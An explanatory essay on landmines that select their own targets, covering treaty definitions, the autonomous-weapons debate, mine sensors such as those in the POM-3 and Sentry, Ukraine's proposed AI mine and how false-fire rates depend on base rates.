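# Landmines That Select Their Own Targets: Telling Soldiers from Civilians, Failure over Time and Loss of Control

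## What a landmine that selects its targets is

A landmine is an explosive charge that soldiers leave on, under or near the ground for a passing person or vehicle to set off. The two main landmine treaties, Amended Protocol II of 1996 and the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, both define a mine roughly as a device that explodes through the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A charge that goes off only when a soldier at a distance presses a button does not meet this definition. The people who lay a mine have usually left by the time it explodes, and they do not know who will set it off.

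A target-selecting mine uses sensor data and a stored rule or model to select which passing people or vehicles to attack. Armies have had crude anti-tank versions since the Cold War, but the idea of mines that select among people is newer. In May 2026 Ukraine's digital ministry announced work on mines whose AI would tell soldiers from civilians, as the news agency UNIAN reported in *Украина создаст новые мины, которые сами будут решать, кого подорвать*.

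The announcement came as support for the ban on antipersonnel mines was weakening. Five European states have left the Mine Ban Treaty and Ukraine has declared its own obligations suspended, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*. Landmines and other explosive remnants of war killed at least 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024, according to the same article. About 90 per cent of recorded antipersonnel mine casualties whose status is known are civilians.

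### Kinds of mine, kinds of people

An antipersonnel mine is designed to explode against people, and an anti-vehicle mine, or antitank mine, against vehicles. The distinction matters legally because the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. Either kind can be hand-laid or scatterable. Engineers place hand-laid mines one at a time and can map each of them. Aircraft, artillery or dispensers throw scatterable mines onto the surface, so a map shows at best the area where they should have landed.

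Some mines have a self-destruct mechanism that explodes them after a set time. Self-deactivation only leaves a mine unable to explode as designed, once a part it needs, usually the battery, runs out. A dud is a munition that did not explode when it should have and may still be dangerous. The terms overlap, since a mine that fails to self-destruct is a dud and remains one after its battery runs down.

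The law of war also divides people into combatants and civilians. Combatants are, roughly, the members of a warring party's armed forces, apart from medical and religious staff. Everyone else is a civilian and is protected from attack except while taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack a combatant who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

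### From the pressure plate to the classifier

A traditional buried mine has a pressure plate that fires the charge under enough weight, regardless of who is standing there. In his essay on anti-vehicle mines, *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024), the German military technology researcher Frank Sauer describes the tripwire mine as having only two states, on and off, and therefore no means of telling a legitimate target from any other. Many anti-vehicle mines have a plate too stiff for a person on foot to set off, but a loaded bus can still be heavy enough to do so.

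A sensor turns heat, sound, movement or a magnetic disturbance into a signal. Electronics can compare that signal with a stored value before the mine is triggered, so the mine can detect a passer-by without exploding.

A mine can select its targets by measuring a single quantity. Sauer's example is the PARM, a German anti-vehicle mine built on 1980s technology, which stands beside a route and fires a warhead horizontally into the side of a tank. Its sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable, and the amount of light passing through the cable shows how hard something is pressing on it. A tank presses hard enough to fire the mine, but a car does not. Sauer points out that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might also set the mine off, by putting enough pressure on one spot of the cable.

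More elaborate anti-vehicle mines compare several sensor readings with a stored signature, the pattern of sound, heat or shape characteristic of a type of vehicle. Sauer imagines a PARM that does this with a machine-learning classifier, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A thermal camera would record an approaching vehicle's silhouette and heat, a microphone would record its sound, and the old cable would still gauge its weight. The mine would fire only if all of these matched a T-72, a Russian main battle tank. No such PARM exists, but Sauer notes that some mines now entering the market work in much the same way.

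An operator could also turn his imagined mine on and off over a network. He describes networked anti-vehicle mines that can be deactivated remotely as a cornerstone of the defensive lines that the Baltic states, Finland and Poland are establishing. Such mines let these countries' own troops cross the field when they need to, and are easier to recover afterwards. A network can also carry sensor readings to an operator who decides on each explosion. If the munition can explode only on the operator's command, it is no longer a mine as the treaties define one, because the passer-by doesn't set it off.

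Sauer concludes that more autonomy is better than less in one application, anti-vehicle mines, because a mine with several sensors should hit fewer of the wrong vehicles than one with a cable. The argument is persuasive for tanks, which are military objects by nature and differ from civilian traffic in weight, shape and noise. It does not extend to mines that have to tell soldiers from civilians.

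That ambition is older than the present interest in AI. In *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), a US National Research Council committee sought replacements that would distinguish "friends, foes, and noncombatants rapidly and reliably" and be easy to recover after a war. The committee also warned that weapons become more vulnerable to breakdowns and enemy countermeasures as they grow more complex.

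### Three meanings of "smart"

People call a mine "smart" if it can self-destruct or self-deactivate, if an operator can switch it on and off from a distance, or if it selects its own targets. Some writers also use the word for experimental minefields whose mines move to close a gap. These abilities come from different parts of the weapon, and a mine can have any one of them without the others.

A mine's ability to select targets is separate from its ability to deactivate automatically or be switched off remotely. The United States had antipersonnel mines that deactivated themselves on schedule well before 2001, yet the National Research Council still listed telling combatants from noncombatants as a new requirement. While those mines were live, a civilian could set them off as easily as a soldier could. An army could also add a remote switch to a tripwire mine with no timer. An operator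 could then turn the mine off to let a patrol through, but whenever it was on, it would explode against whoever came along. The PARM combines target selection with automatic deactivation and has no remote switch. Without automatic deactivation, its cable would still distinguish tanks from cars.

| Mine | Ends its own life | Operator can switch it off | Chooses its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buried pressure mine | No | No | No |
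| Self-deactivating tripwire mine | Yes | No | No |
| Tripwire mine with a remote switch (hypothetical) | No | Yes | No |
| PARM without automatic deactivation (hypothetical) | No | No | Yes, by weight |
| PARM | Yes | No | Yes, by weight |
| Sauer's AI-enabled PARM (hypothetical) | Not specified | Yes | Yes, by several sensors |

Confusing these abilities leads to legal mistakes. The Mine Ban Treaty has no exception for mines that deactivate themselves, so a self-deactivating antipersonnel mine is illegal for every state in the treaty. Sauer is therefore wrong to say that automatic deactivation makes the PARM compatible with the treaty. The PARM falls outside the ban because it is designed for use against vehicles. The US government recognized this rule in its 1999 national security strategy, quoted by the National Research Council, which made signing the treaty conditional on finding alternatives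 to American self-deactivating antipersonnel mines.

The word "smart" in an announcement or a sales brochure is little evidence of what a mine can do. A legal reviewer needs separate evidence for each ability, because a test of the classifier doesn't show whether the timer works.

### With power and without it

A mine that senses and computes needs electricity, and the battery divides its life into two periods.

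While the mine has power, its sensors and classifier determine whether it explodes. They can be wrong, so the mine may explode against a civilian or let an enemy soldier walk past. Their quality matters in this period, and so does the remote switch, since its radio receiver needs power too. A sensor may fail or mud may cover a lens while the battery still has plenty of charge. Whether the mine then explodes depends on how the designers made it respond to a missing reading.

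Once its battery is flat, the mine can no longer select targets and the operator can no longer communicate with it. But the explosive may still go off in a fire or when someone tries to take the mine apart. A farmer who digs one up cannot see whether the battery is flat. Clearance teams have to treat it as live, however well its classifier once told soldiers from civilians, and the land around it stays out of use until they have cleared it.

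Self-destruction is meant to prevent the second period, because a mine that blows itself up on time leaves no main charge behind. If it fails, self-deactivation is the fallback. This is an improvement on the mechanical pressure mine, which needs no battery and can go on working as designed for decades. But the improvement depends on whether every designed way of setting off the mine needs the battery, which a reviewer should check. If the mine has a mechanical trigger as a backup, it can still be set off after it loses power, but it can no longer select its targets.

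### Is an ordinary mine already an autonomous weapon?

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the parent treaty of Amended Protocol II, for more than ten years, and landmines have been an awkward case throughout. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this standard view covers even landmines, which they regard as a defect. They concede that a definition broad enough to include mines and missile interceptors may be useful for discussing basic norms of control. But it would arguably also cover a chatbot that picks out foreign users and sends them propaganda, and they think such a wide category confuses most debates.

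The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts a broad definition of autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once a human has activated it, sensor readings trigger the use of force on the basis of a generalised "target profile". The sensor may measure weight, and the weapon need not use AI, so mines qualify as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The ICRC's reasoning starts from the fact that the user does not know the specific target, since the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, as the ICRC explains elsewhere. Including mines also helps the ICRC answer states that see too little evidence of harm to justify new rules. It replies that the dangers of victim-activated weapons are well documented, and that states restricted landmines for this reason in 1980 and again in 1996.

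Sauer disagrees about the tripwire mine, which he thinks selects nothing, but he accepts that anti-vehicle mines with sensors have a crude autonomy. He and the ICRC define "select" differently. For the ICRC, it is enough that no human picks the particular person or vehicle. Sauer requires that the weapon be able to pass over one candidate and fire at another. His definition is closer to ordinary English, but it is hard to apply in borderline cases. The PARM measures pressure and does not fire at cars. A buried antitank mine with a stiff plate also does not go off under anything too light, because it has a spring that serves the same purpose as the PARM's cable. Either answer is defensible for the pressure mine, but a mine with an AI classifier is autonomous under both definitions.

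The draft from the UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), similarly describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A pressure plate doesn't identify anything in the ordinary sense, so a plain mine probably falls outside this description, and the draft leaves room to exclude other types of system later. As safeguards on the weapons it covers, the draft calls on states to ensure that someone can deactivate them in time, or that they have self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms, or both.

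When the group settled its wording in September 2026, the chair put on record that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the wording covers a weapon that itself determines its targets within a category. "Enemy soldiers" is such a category. The text makes an exception where the people planning an attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. Ireland objected, in a session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that the operator's assessment of those targets gets worse the longer the system operates. This objection is especially relevant to mines because few weapons stay in place as long before they are triggered.

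If an autonomous weapon is defined by its capabilities, a mine with a flat battery would, read strictly, no longer be one, because it can't identify anything, even though it still holds its explosive. Lundgren and Wood similarly object that the standard definition, read strictly, excludes systems that have malfunctioned, and they would look to what the designers intended the system to do. The choice of definition makes little practical difference for such a mine, because the rules on mines and explosive remnants apply to it.

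The label "autonomous weapon" could come to matter a good deal for a live mine. The ICRC (2026) wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons from targeting humans directly and restricts the rest to objects that are military by nature. Under such a treaty, an antipersonnel mine with a classifier would be illegal however accurate it was, while Sauer's tank-hunting mine could remain legal. No such treaty exists yet. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not agree that it would be binding. Until a binding treaty exists, the law on mines and the general rules of war apply to target-selecting mines.

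## What a mine can sense, and what it would need to know

Whether the law allows an attack on someone depends on facts such as whether he belongs to an army, has surrendered or is taking part in the fighting. No sensor measures these facts directly. The designers of a target-selecting mine therefore have to choose a pattern in weight, vibration or heat to treat as a sign of a soldier or a tank, and the mine will misclassify every civilian who produces that pattern.

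### Pressure plates and tripwires

A pressure plate responds to force on a small patch of ground. *Explosive Ordnance Guide for Ukraine* (Seddon, 2025), a reference book for bomb-disposal specialists, lists the load that sets off many mines. The Soviet-designed PMN, which may be the most common antipersonnel mine ever made, explodes under a load of roughly 8 to 25 kilograms, and the later PMN-4 under only 5 to 10. A typical two-year-old weighs about 12 kilograms. A stiffer plate could spare toddlers, but it could not distinguish soldiers from farmers, who weigh about the same.

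Weight is a better guide to vehicles, but it can't distinguish a military vehicle from a civilian one that is just as heavy. The TM-62M, an anti-vehicle mine widely used in Ukraine since 2014, usually has a fuze that takes more than 150 kilograms to trigger. A one-tonne car puts about 250 kilograms on each wheel, so it can set off the mine. The Yugoslav-designed TMRP-6 takes 350 kilograms, so the same car might pass over it safely, but a loaded van would set it off. Soldiers can also fit the TMRP-6 with a tilt rod, an upright stick that sets off the mine when the underside of a vehicle pushes it over. This takes less than 2 kilograms of force, which a person on foot can supply.

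A tripwire responds to a pull. The Russian POM-2, a scatterable antipersonnel mine, throws out four 9.5-metre wires, and Seddon puts the pull needed to trigger it at about 300 grams. One can infer from such a pull that something moved through the wire, but not whether it was a soldier, a child or a dog.

### Magnetic sensors

Steel distorts the magnetic field around it, and a magnetic sensor measures the change. Such sensors suit anti-vehicle mines because a tank produces a large change even when its tracks miss the mine. The mine can then explode under the tank's belly, where the armour is thin.

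The reading depends on both the amount of steel and its distance. The field of a compact magnetic object weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so an object a thousand times weaker gives the same reading at a tenth of the distance. Electronics can reduce this ambiguity by tracking how the signal rises and falls as a vehicle passes. But an army lorry and a grain lorry contain similar amounts of steel, and some fuzes respond to far less. Even a motorbike could reportedly set off the Swedish FFV 028, an anti-tank mine from the 1970s.

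Seddon warns that a hand-held or vehicle-mounted detector could set off the German version of that mine, the DM-31. The problem extends beyond old stock. Paul Heslop, who heads the UN Mine Action Service in Ukraine, describes the same danger from some of the high-tech mines now in use there (de Bray, 2026, *Deminers race to keep up with military technology*). A mine meant for tanks can therefore explode when a civilian on foot tries to remove it.

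A magnetic sensor might pick out a person with a rifle at very short range, but the signal falls with the cube of distance, so a rifle eight metres away gives about one five-hundredth of the signal it gives at one metre. A passive magnetic sensor also responds mainly to iron and steel, which are in hoes and bicycles too, and a steel bicycle contains several times as much metal as a rifle.

### Footsteps and the POM-3

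A seismic sensor measures vibration in the ground. It is the most common type in a survey of unattended ground sensors by DSIAC (2018), a US Defense Department information centre. DSIAC considers it effective at detecting people, wheeled and tracked vehicles, and helicopters. Footsteps have a rhythm that engines lack, and the rhythm of a four-legged animal differs from that of a person.

Russia's POM-3 senses ground vibrations to attack people who have not touched anything. Rockets scatter the mine, a parachute sets its orientation as it falls, and a probe goes into the soil when it lands. According to *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)* by F. and Jenzen-Jones, the electronics compare vibrations with stored seismic signatures and check that the signal is strong and growing, which indicates that the source is coming closer. If both tests succeed, a small charge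 throws the warhead to about chest height, where it explodes. Human Rights Watch (2022) reports that Ukrainian bomb technicians found examples in the Kharkiv region in March 2022.

The mine can probably tell people from animals. Seddon relays reports that it distinguishes people from wild animals and vehicles. Wojciech Furmanek, an engineer and lieutenant colonel at Poland's Military University of Technology, says in Modzelewska's interview, *POM-3 Medalion. Miny, które "wiedzą", kiedy zbliża się do nich człowiek*, that the Soviet Union already had a seismic fuze for antipersonnel mines in the 1970s. He thinks a child's lighter footsteps could also make an explosion less likely. That tendency is plausible, but it is a weak safeguard because a child close by and an adult farther away can shake the sensor equally hard, and the type of soil affects both signals.

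Claims that the POM-3 can do more than this go back at least to 2015. DefenseMirror's *Russia Develops Landmine With 'Electronic Brain'* (2015) relayed Russian media reports and stated that the mine could distinguish soldiers from civilians and would explode only when an armed person approached. The article quotes one named Russian official on the security of the microchip and cites another on the self-destruct timer, but it does not attribute the claim about civilians to anyone.

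F. and Jenzen-Jones call that claim implausible, given what is public about the mine's sensors. They also mention a claim that artificial intelligence lets the POM-3 recognise friendly soldiers, but no independent source has established this. Vibration alone gives no reason to believe it, because Russian and Ukrainian soldiers walk alike, in similar boots and under similar loads.

A second sensor could make the claim about armed people less far-fetched. Furmanek had heard that a newer version was to include a magnetic sensor for detecting weapons or body armour, and F. and Jenzen-Jones allow that one might be present or planned. Seddon's 2025 entry, written after three years of finds in Ukraine, lists only the seismic sensor. Furmanek points out that even if the magnetic sensor exists, the person approaching may be a civilian wheeling a bicycle. He expects a mine with working sensors to be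 most dangerous to adults carrying metal objects, a group that includes many people in farming areas.

Clearance organisations do not trust their lives to the POM-3's supposed ability to tell soldiers from civilians. Teams from the HALO Trust, a demining charity, stay out of some Ukrainian villages altogether because of the mine, according to Digi24's *Ucraina, presărată cu mine terestre la o scară nemaiîntâlnită*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. Their caution does not disprove the Russian claim, since unarmed deminers still carry metal tools.

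Even a mine that recognised soldiers perfectly could harm civilians near them. F. and Jenzen-Jones give the POM-3 an effective range of 8 to 13 metres, and Human Rights Watch puts the radius at 16 metres. The fragments fly in all directions, so a mine that correctly identifies a soldier on a village street also hits the people beside him. A reviewer therefore has to consider the people around the target as well as the target's identity. The seismic trigger gives the POM-3 no special legal status, because Landmine Monitor's *Russian Federation* counts a munition that the victim sets off through a seismic fuze as an antipersonnel mine.

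### Sound, heat, radar and cameras

An acoustic sensor is a microphone, and because engines and tank tracks have recognisable sounds, a classifier can often work out what type of vehicle is coming. Russia's PTKM-1R, an anti-vehicle mine, has four acoustic and two seismic sensors, and its makers claim that it classifies vehicles and prioritises armoured ones. Seddon repeats the claim but cautions that little information about the mine exists. Sound is a poor way to identify people on foot. A microphone might pick up speech, and software can tell Russian from Ukrainian, but many Ukrainians speak Russian.

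A passive infrared sensor measures the heat that objects give off, while an active one sends out infrared light and measures what comes back. The Russian TM-83, which stands beside a road and fires a slug of metal into a vehicle's side, can use an infrared sensor. So can the PARM 2, a successor to the German mine with the fibre-optic cable. A hot engine stands out against a cool background. A thermal camera also shows an object's size and outline, and may show that a person is holding something long. It usually does not show printed letters or the colours of a uniform, and body heat does not distinguish a prisoner from his guard.

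Radar measures distance and speed by sending out radio waves and reading their echoes. Swinging arms and legs leave a pattern in the echo that a car does not. Knowing the distance would help distinguish a nearby child from an adult farther away. Metal strengthens the echo, but an object's size and angle also affect its strength, so a strong echo does not identify a rifle.

An ordinary visible-light camera captures most of the clues that a human sentry uses, including uniforms, weapons, emblems and raised hands. It needs enough light and a clear view, which grass, fog, smoke or mud on the lens can block. It also cannot lie underground with the charge. Seddon's entries on mines list neither radar nor cameras, so the sensors that would provide the most information about a person have the least record of use in mines.

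Combining sensors can prevent some errors. If the mine explodes only when several sensors detect a match, a tractor that causes a false match on the seismic sensor alone will not set it off. But a farmer carrying a hoe walks like an adult, gives off heat like an adult and carries steel, so seismic, infrared and magnetic sensors could all falsely match him to a soldier. Another sensor would help tell them apart only if it measured something that differs between farmers and soldiers.

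### What the Sentry recognises

Anti-vehicle mines have an easier task, and armies are already buying one called the Sentry, made by the Finnish company Forcit Defence. Lithuania announced its first deliveries in 2024. QOSHE's *NATO Is Building ‘Smart Minefields’ Along the Russian Border* (2026), a repost of an article from The National Interest, says the mine determines whether an armoured vehicle is friendly and explodes only if it is not.

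The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence made a more limited claim. It wrote that the equipment "recognizes and identifies hostile targets" and sets the moment of detonation by itself, but it cited remote deactivation as the way to let friendly forces through. Defence Leaders, reporting on a Czech order for at least 10,000 of the mines, describes them as effective against "targeted types of armoured vehicles". These descriptions most likely mean that the Sentry recognises types of vehicle and that an operator keeps it from exploding under the army's own.

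A tank's type does not always show which army is using it. In Ukraine both armies drive T-72s, and both have captured vehicles from each other, so even a classifier that identified every T-72 correctly could not separate one side's from the other's. This problem may rarely arise on Lithuania's border, because Russian and Belarusian tanks are of Soviet or Russian design and most NATO tanks in the region are not.

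Recognition could also get worse as the mine ages. MilitaryLeak (2024) repeats the announcement and adds that the Sentry has a shelf life of 25 years. Armies replace and rebuild many vehicles in that time, so if the Sentry relies on stored signatures, a buyer should ask who can update them and what the mine does when it detects a vehicle that matches none of them.

The same QOSHE article also describes a project led by the Polish company MBF Group, which wants to build minefields with seismic and acoustic detectors, remote activation and an encrypted radio network. The project has demonstrated a prototype in real conditions. The article says smart mines stay inert when "friendly or neutral targets are nearby", but seismic and acoustic detectors cannot establish that someone is neutral. If these mines do stay inert near friendly or neutral people, it will mostly be because an operator has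 identified them.

### Ukraine's plan

In May 2026, Ukraine's digital ministry announced a more ambitious idea, AI mines, which acting minister Oleksandr Borniakov presented at the Black Sea Security Forum in Odesa. UNIAN reports that the AI would distinguish not only friend from foe but also categories such as child, adult, civilian, soldier and armed person. 24 Канал, a Ukrainian news outlet, also reported that the AI would have to determine whether the person had a weapon.

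Borniakov gave three examples of people who could cross the minefield without the mine exploding: someone under one metre tall, whom the AI would identify as a child; someone whose body armour carries the letters "UN"; and someone on whom the AI detects nothing metallic. He thought this could work autonomously.

Neither outlet mentions a sensor, a test or a prototype, and the ministry does not appear to have published more details since. Borniakov gave these examples at a conference, and they may not be the whole specification. But they are the only rules on record, and they give some indication of the hardware.

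Reading letters on a vest requires a camera, and estimating height probably does too. A single image is not enough to estimate height, because a tall person far away and a short one nearby can fill the same part of the picture, so the system also needs to measure or estimate distance. A camera cannot find keys in a pocket, so the third rule requires a separate metal sensor, which has a much shorter range. The camera may have a clear view of someone 30 metres away, but the mine cannot check for metal until that person is within a few metres. If the designers let it explode before then, it will do so without applying the third rule.

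All three rules also list reasons not to explode, which suggests a mine that explodes against anyone who does not qualify for an exemption. Sauer's imagined anti-tank mine instead stays inert unless readings from several sensors match a T-72. The difference matters most when information is missing. If mud hides the letters on a vest, a mine built on exemptions explodes, while one that must first recognise a target does not. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Ukraine and Russia, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and a mine that explodes by default reverses that presumption.

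### Six people in the minefield

The table applies only Borniakov's three example rules to six people. Each has something metallic, if only a phone or a belt buckle, and none wears a vest marked "UN".

| Person | Result under the three rules | Lawful target? | Could better sensors correct or improve the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer with a hoe | Explodes | No | Yes, if they tell a hoe from a rifle |
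| Child 1.2 metres tall | Explodes | No | Yes, in most cases |
| Wounded or surrendering soldier | Explodes, unless he is crawling | No | Only when the signs are plain |
| Military medic | Explodes | No | Partly, if an emblem is visible |
| Armed policeman | Explodes | Usually not | No |
| Soldier in civilian clothes | Explodes | Yes | No, and they could make it worse |

If all six are upright, the mine explodes six times, as one with a pressure plate would, and only the explosion against the soldier in civilian clothes is correct. Even that one is correct by accident, since the mine explodes against him for the same reason as against the farmer.

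Some of these mistakes come from crude measurement. A typical child reaches one metre at about three and a half and 1.2 metres at about seven, so the height rule covers toddlers and leaves out nearly every child of school age. A classifier that also used body proportions and gait would recognise most seven-year-olds as children, but teenagers would remain difficult. A good camera at close range should distinguish a hoe from a rifle most of the time, and the designers could set the metal sensor to ignore keys and phones.

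Better sensors would not be enough to identify combatants, because carrying a weapon does not make someone a combatant. A farmer who carries a hunting rifle, or who keeps a gun against looters, is a civilian. Police are normally civilians too, but they can lose their protection if the state incorporates them into its armed forces, or while they take a direct part in the fighting, as police units at the front sometimes do. An officer's equipment may not show whether either condition applies, since an officer directing an evacuation and one on his way to an assault may wear the same vest and carry the same weapon.

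A military medic wears a uniform and may carry a light weapon to defend himself and his patients. Designers could spare some medics by adding a rule for the red cross, as Borniakov proposes for the letters "UN". But the emblem only signals a protection that the medic has because of his work, and he keeps that protection when his armband is dirty, turned away from the camera or missing. Exempting people by their markings also gives enemy soldiers a reason to wear those markings. That would be a war crime if it led to killing, but a mine cannot check whether the wearer is entitled to them, and an army that fears the trick has a reason to drop the exemption.

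Surrender is harder still to detect, because a soldier has to communicate it to the other side. Furmanek observes that a person approaching a POM-3 usually doesn't know it is there until it goes off. A soldier walking across to surrender therefore has no reason to raise his hands, and his intention changes nothing that a seismic or magnetic sensor measures. If he does raise his hands or hold up a white cloth, a camera could record it and a well-trained classifier might respond correctly. Wounded soldiers can also be hard to recognise. A man lying still with an obvious injury may be recognisable, but one crawling away from the fighting looks much like one crawling towards it. Borniakov's height rule would probably spare both crawling men, because it would classify them as children.

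Better recognition does not help a mine identify a soldier in civilian clothes. He is a lawful target because he belongs to an army, but he has removed the visible sign of it. A classifier that is better at recognising uniforms will let him pass more reliably. It will also more often mistake civilians who wear camouflage, such as hunters or volunteers in surplus army jackets, for soldiers.

A human sentry also judges by appearances and sometimes shoots the wrong person, but can shout a challenge, wait for an answer, ask for papers or radio a commander who knows that a police convoy is due. These steps provide information that isn't visible in the scene. A mine with a camera and no link to a human has only a few seconds of images, and even a better camera cannot show a person's intentions or a government's decree.

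### Is an imperfect rule better than none?

Defenders of Ukraine's plan could reply that they do not need to solve any of these problems, because the old mine would have killed the people in the cases above anyway. A pressure-plate mine explodes under anyone heavy enough to set it off. A mine with Borniakov's three rules would not explode for a three-year-old, an aid worker in a marked vest or a villager with no metal on her. They could argue that even if it exploded for every farmer and policeman, it would harm fewer civilians than the pressure plate, and each further rule would save more of them.

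A mine that spares the three-year-old is better than one that kills the child, but the argument depends on the old and the new mine meeting the same people, which they probably would not. To set off a PMN, someone has to step on a disc 11 centimetres across. If a mine with the POM-3's shorter effective range of 8 metres reacts to anyone within that distance, it covers a strip 16 metres wide, more than 140 times the width of the disc. Each such mine would have to spare more than 99 per cent of the civilians who came within reach to do as little harm as a PMN. The three rules would spare far fewer, since nearly all adults carry some metal.

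An army might need far fewer of the new mines to block the same field, which would restore much of the advantage. If one new mine replaced 140 pressure mines, civilians would encounter the two kinds about equally often, and every person spared would be a gain. But commanders who believe that their mines spare civilians may also lay them closer to villages, where they would kill people who would otherwise have been safe. A reviewer who hears the developers' argument should therefore ask how many mines the army intends to lay, and where.

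The comparison with a pressure plate also assumes that the army would otherwise use pressure plates. It may be able to use an obstacle without explosives, an anti-vehicle mine or a charge that explodes only on an operator's command. A mine that spares some civilians is much less impressive when compared with these alternatives.

The developers could improve their case by reversing the default, so that the mine exploded only when it recognised a rifle in someone's hands and stayed inert whenever the view was poor. This would spare the farmer, most children and many of the wounded, though the policeman and the armed medic would still be in danger. It would also let more enemy soldiers through, particularly at night, which an army laying mines to stop an assault may not accept.

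## Measuring how often a mine mistakes a civilian for a soldier

An encounter is one occasion on which someone comes within a mine's sensing range. The mine is meant to explode if the person is an enemy combatant and stay inert if the person is a civilian. If it explodes for a civilian, that is a false fire, and if it fails to explode for an enemy combatant, that is a miss. The false-fire rate is the share of encounters with civilians that end in a false fire, and the miss rate is the share of encounters with enemy combatants that end in a miss.

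Test results should list surrendering or badly wounded soldiers, military medics and the army's own troops separately from both civilians and combatants. A surrendering or badly wounded soldier is not a civilian, but if testers count him as a combatant, the mine's miss rate will rise when it correctly does not detonate.

### The firing threshold

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no. In a mine, the score would measure how closely the sensor readings resemble those a soldier would produce, and the mine would explode if the score passed a threshold. If the designers raise the threshold, the mine is set off by fewer civilians but misses more soldiers. To reduce both errors at once, they need better sensors or a better classifier.

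Nowak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour*, measured the trade-off between missed and false detections in a civilian camera system that detects children at workplaces. On 58 hand-labelled items, a lenient setting found 83 per cent of the children, but 36 per cent of its detections were wrong. A stricter setting cut wrong detections to 10 per cent but found only 60 per cent of the children. Both settings had the same F1 score, a standard measure that combines the two kinds of error, so the score is no help in choosing between them. Nowak argues that the choice depends on which error does more harm, and that the child-protection organisation should make it instead of the developers.

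Setting a mine's firing threshold means choosing how many more civilians an army is prepared to kill in order to stop more soldiers. A legal reviewer should find out who sets the threshold and whether troops can change it in the field. The reviewer also needs both error rates at the same setting, because a developer could truthfully quote the false-fire rate from a strict setting and the miss rate from a lenient one, though the mine could not achieve both at once.

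### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy is the share of encounters in which the mine responds correctly. A mine that never explodes is 99 per cent accurate where 99 per cent of passers-by are civilians, and one that explodes at everyone is 90 per cent accurate where 90 per cent are soldiers, even though it explodes at every civilian.

Real test results can also mislead, because two methods with the same overall accuracy can differ in how often they make a particular mistake. *Collaborative Multi-sensor Classification via Sparsity-based Representation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) compared twelve methods on US Army Research Laboratory recordings of people passing a set of sensors, some of them leading horses, dogs or other animals. Two of the methods each classified 44 of 60 passes correctly, or 73 per cent. One recognised all 30 passes by people without animals but only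 14 of the 30 with animals. The other recognised 21 of the passes without animals and 23 of those with animals. If a mine had to spare the people leading animals, it would wrongly explode in 16 of 30 encounters with the first method and in 7 with the second.

### The same mine in two places

The base rate is the share of encounters that involve combatants. Suppose the mines in a minefield explode in 95 per cent of encounters with combatants and 1 per cent of encounters with civilians, and that there are 1,000 encounters in total.

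| | At the front | After the front has moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with combatants | 900 | 10 |
| Encounters with civilians | 100 | 990 |
| Explosions against combatants | 855 | 9.5 |
| Explosions against civilians | 1 | 9.9 |
| Explosions that hit civilians | 1 in 856 | About 10 in 19 |
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Both columns describe the same mine. Its accuracy is higher in the second column because it misclassifies a smaller share of civilians than of combatants, and nearly everyone in that place is a civilian. But half of its explosions there hit civilians, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the mine works better there.

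For any mine with false-fire rate *f*, miss rate *m* and base rate *b*, the share of explosions that hit civilians is *f*(1 − *b*) divided by *f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*)*b*. With the rates above, that share reaches one half when about one encounter in 100 involves a combatant. To keep the share at 1 in 856 after the front has moved away, the mine would need a false-fire rate of about 1 in 89,000.

A manufacturer cannot put the base rate on a data sheet, because it depends on where and when the army uses the mine. Someone has to estimate how many soldiers and civilians will walk past while the mine is live, including the farmers who return when the fighting stops. An estimate made on the day the mine is laid will usually understate the share of civilians later on.

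### The closest public tests: radar and rifles

No army or manufacturer appears to have published false-fire or miss rates for a target-selecting antipersonnel mine. The nearest evidence comes from research on related tasks, most of which are easier than the task the mine must perform.

Radar research comes closest to this subject because some of it tries to distinguish armed from unarmed people. *Data Segmentation and Fusion for Classification of Armed Personnel Using Micro-Doppler Signatures* (Focante, de Martín and Coutino, 2023) used recordings of 35 people walking straight towards a radar from 40 metres away. Each person walked twice with empty hands and twice holding a metal object in both hands, as one might hold a rifle. The researchers tested the classifier only on people whose recordings had not been used to train it. They reported its accuracy only on a chart whose scale ends at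 90 per cent, without exact figures.

The classifier's main clue is arm swing, which shows up in the radar echo and largely disappears when both hands hold something. A farmer holding a spade in front of him and a woman carrying a baby also keep their arms still. A soldier with his rifle slung across his back may swing his arms normally. The unarmed walkers in the study had nothing in their hands, so the result is weak evidence about civilians who are carrying things, as people near a front line often are.

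Wan and Habib (2025), in *High-Resolution Radar Sensors for Human Gait Classification*, a master's thesis from Lund University, tried to distinguish ordinary walking, walking with hands in pockets and walking with a box. Their classifier scored well on the validation data but worse on the test data, a sign that it was fitted too closely to its training examples. A test for a mine would have to combine the two studies and compare people carrying rifles with people carrying boxes, tools or children.

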